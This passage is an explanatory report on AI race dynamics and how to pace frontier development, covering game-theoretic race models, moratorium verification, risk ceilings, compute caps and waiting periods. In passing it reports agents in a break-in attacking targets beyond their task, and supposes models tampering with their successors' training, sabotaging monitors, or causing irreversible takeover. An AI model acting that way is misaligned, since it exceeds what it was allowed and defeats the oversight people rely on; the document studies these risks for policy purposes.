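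Competition puts pressure on careful firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company delaying a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The loss could be permanent. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce each other until followers can no longer catch up.

### Replacing a rival or joining it

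The argument works if the careful company replaces its rival, but it may only join it. If both build their systems, and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8 percent. That is worse than the rival's 10 percent alone. Let *d* be the chance that the careful company's entry stops the rival from building its system. Entry lowers the total risk only if

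$$0.02d + 0.118(1-d) < 0.10,$$

which means *d* must be above about 18 percent. If the competition also made the rival hurry, so that its own risk rose to 13 percent, *d* would have to be above 37 percent. So far, no laboratory's lead has stopped the others from building similar models, so a company that relies on this argument should explain why its own success would.

Equally careful firms can also accept too much total risk if each considers only the risk it adds. Suppose five firms each add an independent 2 percent risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one firm dropped out, the total would fall by only 1.8 percentage points, to 7.8 percent. If each firm thinks the benefits justify adding 2 percent, all five go ahead.

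The benefits don't add up the way the risks do, because a second cure for a disease is worth much less than the first. If advanced AI is worth a 5 percent risk in total, it would be reasonable for one of these firms to build it, but not for all five.

### Why firms race even when they expect to lose

The marginal-risk argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Researchers have tried to work out how rivals would respond by modelling AI races. An early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team chooses once how much care to take, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). The team with the highest score for ability minus care wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the losers, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

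Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in ability. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can win only by taking slightly less care than *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

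The leader takes as much care as this allows. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's level of care, *s*, is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the loser would still get half the benefit of a safe win, the chance falls to 60 percent. If the teams are level, neither takes any care. The risk therefore depends on how much each side fears losing as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

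In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

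Firms join a race they would all prefer to avoid because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and all racing firms are equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if five firms race and 28 percent if four do. A firm that races with four others can expect 0.7 × 100 ÷ 5 − 0.3 × 300 = −76. If it drops out, it can expect −0.28 × 300 = −84. It is better off racing, although all five would be better off if nobody did. UChicago Harris (2026), the university department where two of the researchers work, suggests this may explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

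The model gives mixed support to common policy proposals. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. But limits on computing power can backfire in a market with few firms, because those firms would have spent part of any extra resources on safety. The effect of the number of firms also varies between models. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes players less reckless.

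### What one laboratory achieves by slowing down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. Gan assumes that three identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going more slowly gives them more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. A laboratory that finishes sooner gets its profits earlier and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

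Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every laboratory takes another month. If only one of *N* laboratories delays, the industry avoids *V*/*N*. The delay costs that laboratory *r* in postponed profits and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in worse odds of winning, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if

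$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule for all the laboratories wouldn't change anyone's odds of winning, so it should require another month whenever *V* is at least *r*. In Gan's example, *r* is 0.25 percent a month, while a laboratory acting alone needs *V* to be at least 8.3 percent.

| | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One follows the common rule, two race | Not reported | 57% |
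| All three follow the common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the assumption of a 75 percent starting risk from the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that the laboratories would race at a set speed. If the starting risk is 25 percent, a common rule cuts it to about 4 percent.

One laboratory's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this comes from the laboratory no longer adding its own hazard. Even if its rivals didn't slow at all, the risk would fall to about 61 percent, so in this model restraint helps even while others continue. But by Gan's formula, the laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent. The model also treats the three laboratories as equally careful, so it doesn't cover the case where a careful company leaves the field to a careless one.

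Gan's model also suggests that safety measures alone won't slow a race. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits with no limit on speed. If such audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories in the model would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 percent.

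### When companies might slow down together

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both and shows why their willingness may not be enough to bring about a pause. When the danger is high compared with the profits from going further, each firm in the paper's model wants to stop only if its rival does. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may keep racing, because neither can count on its rival to respond in time. If news travels quickly enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster.

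A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), examines how much danger it takes for two profit-seeking firms to restrain themselves. In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at top speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

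If the yearly hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\,\alpha.$$

Suppose *g* is one half, α is 20 percent a year and β is 10 percent. The cut-offs are then 5 and 10 percent a year. Below 5 percent, the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would be better off at a safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 10 percent, a safe pace can last and an all-out race can't, though a leader already far above the threshold may keep racing instead of waiting for safety to catch up.

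These firms care only about their own profits, so they would race at a yearly risk of 4 percent, which is 400 times the British limit for a member of the public. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so regulation or a believable promise could move both firms from racing to a safe pace.

Secrecy makes that harder. If firms can hide a model's abilities until they release it, one that abandons the safe pace can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 percent, a hazard of 7 percent lets firms sustain a safe pace even if responses are delayed by up to 4.7 years, but at 5.5 percent the limit is only about one year. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information about rivals' abilities can increase the danger. The results differ because the teams in that paper choose only once, so they can't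 respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Governments that fear each other face a similar choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap in ability between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control, *C*. A value of *C* = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

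In a simplified version with invented odds, the states are equally able, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 80 percent of the time. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above 1.5. If the rival is already racing, pausing gives 0.2 − 0.12*C* and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better only when *C* is above 7.5.

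| Assumptions | Both race | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, loser gets nothing | *C* below 1.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 15% risk, loser gets 30% of a safe win | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 5 | Above 5 |
| 5% risk, loser gets nothing | Below 6.5 | 6.5 to 27.5 | Above 27.5 |

In Jones's calculation with a risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better, so extinction would be about six times as bad as a safe win is good. States with that view should pause at a 15 percent risk if they trust each other, but race at 5 percent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent partly because many of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments estimating a higher risk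 than the median researcher did.

If the states are unequal, the leader may be willing to pause while the follower, with less to lose, sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to become more likely as fear of losing control grows. They cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

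### What an agreement would have to check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a moratorium in which the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

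Chips are practical to control because few companies make them and frontier training needs thousands. Research on better algorithms is much harder to control because it needs no large building and leaves little for an inspector to count. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that as algorithms improve, any chips the agreement fails to control become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithm research too, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

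Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started cheating at the start of the pause, but under 6 months if it started two years later. The other side would have less time to respond, so both would have to pay for closer monitoring, which after about 19 months would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

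Halving the cost of monitoring extends the time the agreement stays workable to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause. The estimates for the agreement depend on assumed costs and benefits, but they give a reason to develop cheap monitoring before a pause begins and to limit the growth of computing power during it.

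Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that any such agreement could last. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argues that governments worried enough to sign would also know that a lead of a few months might be decisive, so "breakout" would be too tempting. This objection is serious if the winner would dominate everyone else, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether it would in *Against racing to AGI*.

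Rivals have made verifiable agreements before, including the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to stop if the evidence gets worse. Countries can develop this ability without first agreeing on whether to use it.

### Authoritarian rivals

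Carlsmith worries that restraint could give up ground to authoritarian governments and concentrate power in whichever body controls AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead and create some new openings for authoritarian power, but they think a race would create more.

How much this should matter depends on how a rival's victory compares with a catastrophe. Suppose a democracy that races has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and, if there is none, a 70 percent chance of winning. With restraint, the figures are 10 percent and 50 percent. Let its own safe win be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a rival's safe win *v*. Racing is better only if

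$$0.8\,(0.7 + 0.3v) > 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5v),$$

which means *v* must be below about 0.52. Someone who thinks life under a rival's AI would be nearly as bad as extinction should race, and someone who thinks it would be bad but much better than extinction should not. If racing left the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, it would be better for any *v* below 1, so people who doubt that racing adds danger will reach a different answer even if they agree about the rival.

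The answer also depends on the rival's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so. If they are right, a government that accepts more risk because it expects its rival to go ahead anyway makes the rival more likely to go ahead.

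## Can a ceiling on risk be enforced while development continues?

A government that wants neither a race nor a ban could let companies keep developing AI as long as the risk stays below a ceiling. To enforce the ceiling, it would need a way to measure the risk. The companies would also have to make their systems safer quickly enough to keep developing them without losing the lead to a foreign rival.

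### Where 1 percent a month comes from

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave an example cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines takeoff as the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example, the group supposes that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

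Three frontier companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a separate 1 percent risk, the total is

$$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 42\%,$$

which is close to the 40 percent target. The group therefore chose the cap by asking how low the United States could get the risk by acting alone. It didn't ask how much risk the benefits would justify. It would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up.

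The group calls the cap of one percent a month "enormously high" in one sense. It works out to about 1 in 73,000 per hour for an event that could permanently disempower or kill everyone, while aviation's limit is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The group thinks companies might still find the cap extremely hard to meet. During an AI takeoff, a training run could produce a far stronger model than anyone expected, and staff would need plans for that in advance.

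### Safety research against the clock

Gan uses the same example to work out whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. In Gan's model, capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and the hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the state hazard from operating a model of capability $F$, $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard from the current model and every later one.

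Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce total risk, because it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. It helps if safety researchers use the extra time to raise $S$, but nobody knows how productive they would be.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent together. The regulator can allow up to 12 months of delay, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American companies halted. Merely operating the final model without any safety knowledge would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take 17.2 months if all computing power went into safety research, or 2.9 months per halving. The companies have 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less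 than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the hazard within the ceiling without exceeding 12 months of delay.

A longer lead would make this easier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. If the United States could delay for two years without losing its lead, the minimum productivity in Gan's scenario would fall from 57 to 41 percent of the assumed value.

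### Learning first

Gan's main plan is for companies to stop advancing capabilities for a year and put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop capabilities as they would have at full speed, but a year later. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the delay reduces the share needed for this development from half to an eighth. The rest also goes to safety research.

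Both promises can be kept under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

That loss looks small because most of the five-year value comes late, when the models are much better. Customers would receive no services for the first 30 months. A private company could hardly survive so long without revenue, so the plan would probably need public money. If regulators could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, they could use a version with 7.5 months of learning, after which companies would use 39 percent of their computing power to serve customers. This version would lose less, 4.1 percent of five-year services, and leave the same 8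 percent risk at the assumed productivity.

The ceiling alone would allow far more risk than that. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The AI Futures Project's cap has the same weakness: three companies each incurring 1 percent a month for 30 months would reach 60 percent. Gan points out that a limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total directly. Under such a limit, a company that used most of its allowance early would have little left for its most dangerous models.

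### Which inputs are judgements

Gan took five inputs from the AI Futures Project's example: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 40 percent risk under regulation, the one-year lead and the number of companies. Gan chose most of the other inputs, including an even split between state and step hazard and the assumption that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range.

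The figure for the productivity of safety research is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would produce the 40 percent outcome, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If regulation could reduce the risk only to 60 percent, safety research would be much less productive. The 8 percent result therefore helps show how the assumptions fit together, but it isn't a forecast.

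The starting risk has less effect on whether both promises can be kept. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the ceiling in proportion, the minimum productivity didn't change.

A more fragile assumption is that lessons from early models will still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value over takeoff, the plan requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. In September 2026, Amodei said he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models good enough to learn from, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But models at the end of takeoff might differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023.

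In that case, pausing later could be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, Gan finds that the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9. The remaining risk is then 27 percent, modestly lower than the 30 percent from pausing at once.

### Asking assessors to judge the risk

A regulator could enforce a ceiling directly by requiring each company to present a safety case and having outside assessors judge it. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several assessors the same access as employees and asking each to estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The regulator would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

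This approach leaves a company free to choose how to reduce its risk. The company could slow down, but it could also use a safer, less efficient design, monitor its agents more closely, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor's training. Under a plain speed limit, it would get no credit for these alternatives. A company with a strong safety case could also move faster and use the better models for safety research.

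The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent. Their average is about 1.6 percent, so the company must change something. If the regulator had left out the third assessor, the average would be 0.35 percent and the company could carry on. Disagreements this large are normal for AI risk, so whoever appoints the assessors could largely determine the result. Producing numerical estimates would also be new for assessors. As the AI Futures Project notes, METR's published risk report on AI companies contains none.

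Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies might then go on taking the same risks with official approval, and a regulator could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

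Westover also objects to waiting until a model is dangerous before stopping, even if assessors could identify that moment perfectly. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than expected. A company could also build a dangerous model, decide not to release it, and have it stolen. Telling assessors to include theft and the danger of the next training run in their estimates could partly fix this second problem. The first problem is harder to fix because it requires research that nobody has done yet.

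Westover published this on the AI Futures Project's blog, less than four months after the group called risk limits its best guess at the ideal regime. The two positions are compatible, because the group had warned in August that risk limits would take more preparation than its other options and that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game.

### Limiting research compute

A regulator could instead limit the share of computing power that each company spends on making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. In their illustration of a less strict limit, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent while the share spent serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so companies would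 keep earning money from their existing models. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange a longer slowdown.

To make the cap checkable, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra checks in the full version of the proposal could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies were trying to cheat. They admit that a company could cheat without an outright lie, for example by having research done on another firm's computers or by describing capability research as something else.

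Safety research and capability research often overlap, so they are difficult to separate. The AI Futures Project's August proposal tries to avoid this problem by reserving 25 percent of compute for safety research that companies must publish. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its rivals. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

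The risk depends partly on where the freed compute goes. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving compute from customers to safety research early on, without delaying any new capability. In the baseline case, this alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, by contrast, most of the freed compute goes to customers. This gains time, but in Gan's model time reduces risk mainly through the safety research done in it.

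### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model for research on its successors until a set time after training, such as nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful for research as the newest one, but during a rapid takeoff it would be far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to object to the rule. The waiting period also delays the point at which a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training, and the public would probably get to use new models before companies used them for research.

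In Gan's model, waiting periods can increase risk because they slow progress most late in takeoff, when the AI systems already in use are the most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a 21-month waiting period would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. But the AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff the most valuable, because stronger AI could help with safety research. Across ten versions of Gan's model, the effect of waiting ranges from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point fall, and late delay works better when safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. A company could get some evidence of whether this is happening by measuring how much each new AI system speeds up its safety work.

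*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and says combining the two would be best if it were politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's steps

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then setting common limits among companies in democratic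 countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

- Companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and should disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations should test frontier models, and the government should be able to block both releases and internal use.
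- Outside evaluators should have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency should be able to lengthen the wait.
- The government should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from being sued.

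The last principle needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic and publishes the company's own figures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

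Anthropic has voluntarily taken steps toward these principles. It has brought in evaluators from METR, paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed the full internal use of one. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and promised to wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the company's experimental waiting period is only 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone.

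Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the delayed model can start from better methods. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model.

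The table shows these estimates beside the risk that would remain in Gan's scenario if each delay were a pause at the start of takeoff and safety research continued at its usual rate. The comparison is rough because the estimated delays refer to slightly different milestones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Remaining risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Just under 75% |
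| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 60 to 64% |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | About a year | 40% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's steps barely change the risk, and even the stricter waiting period leaves it above 50 percent. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent would find the same proportional reductions much less urgent. Trying a 14-day wait also has some value as practice, because it would teach a company more about how to run a 90-day one.

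### Limiting risk or limiting speed

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research now while governments negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that good practice can make AI safe. The objection is fair, since neither Amodei's principles nor Anthropic's steps include an estimate of the risk that would remain.

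In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports adjusting the pace of development to how well institutions can cope, but says that nobody has settled what this would mean in practice. If safety research turns out less productive than hoped, a ceiling on risk makes companies wait longer. In Gan's scenario, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if productivity is half the assumed value, and to 52 if it is a quarter. Under a compute cap or a waiting period, the delay stays the same and the risk is higher. A government that fears catastrophe more than losing its lead will therefore prefer a ceiling on risk, while one more worried about its lead will prefer to limit speed with a cap or waiting period.

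A ceiling on risk is the better rule in principle, because it applies to what people want to limit. But if assessors underestimate the risk, companies will wait too little and nobody will know. Compute caps and waiting periods seem the better choice for now, since auditors can check them without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. Safety cases could still help. If one fails because a model has sabotaged its monitors, that is good evidence for slowing down further. A successful case is much weaker evidence for speeding up until assessors know how to recognise a dangerous model that behaves well.

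California's legislature may test this approach with SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026. From April 2027, it would combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period, but it leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. As methods improve, companies could use new models below that threshold for research that the bill would forbid with larger ones. The bill also doesn't require independent checks of companies' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap would begin.
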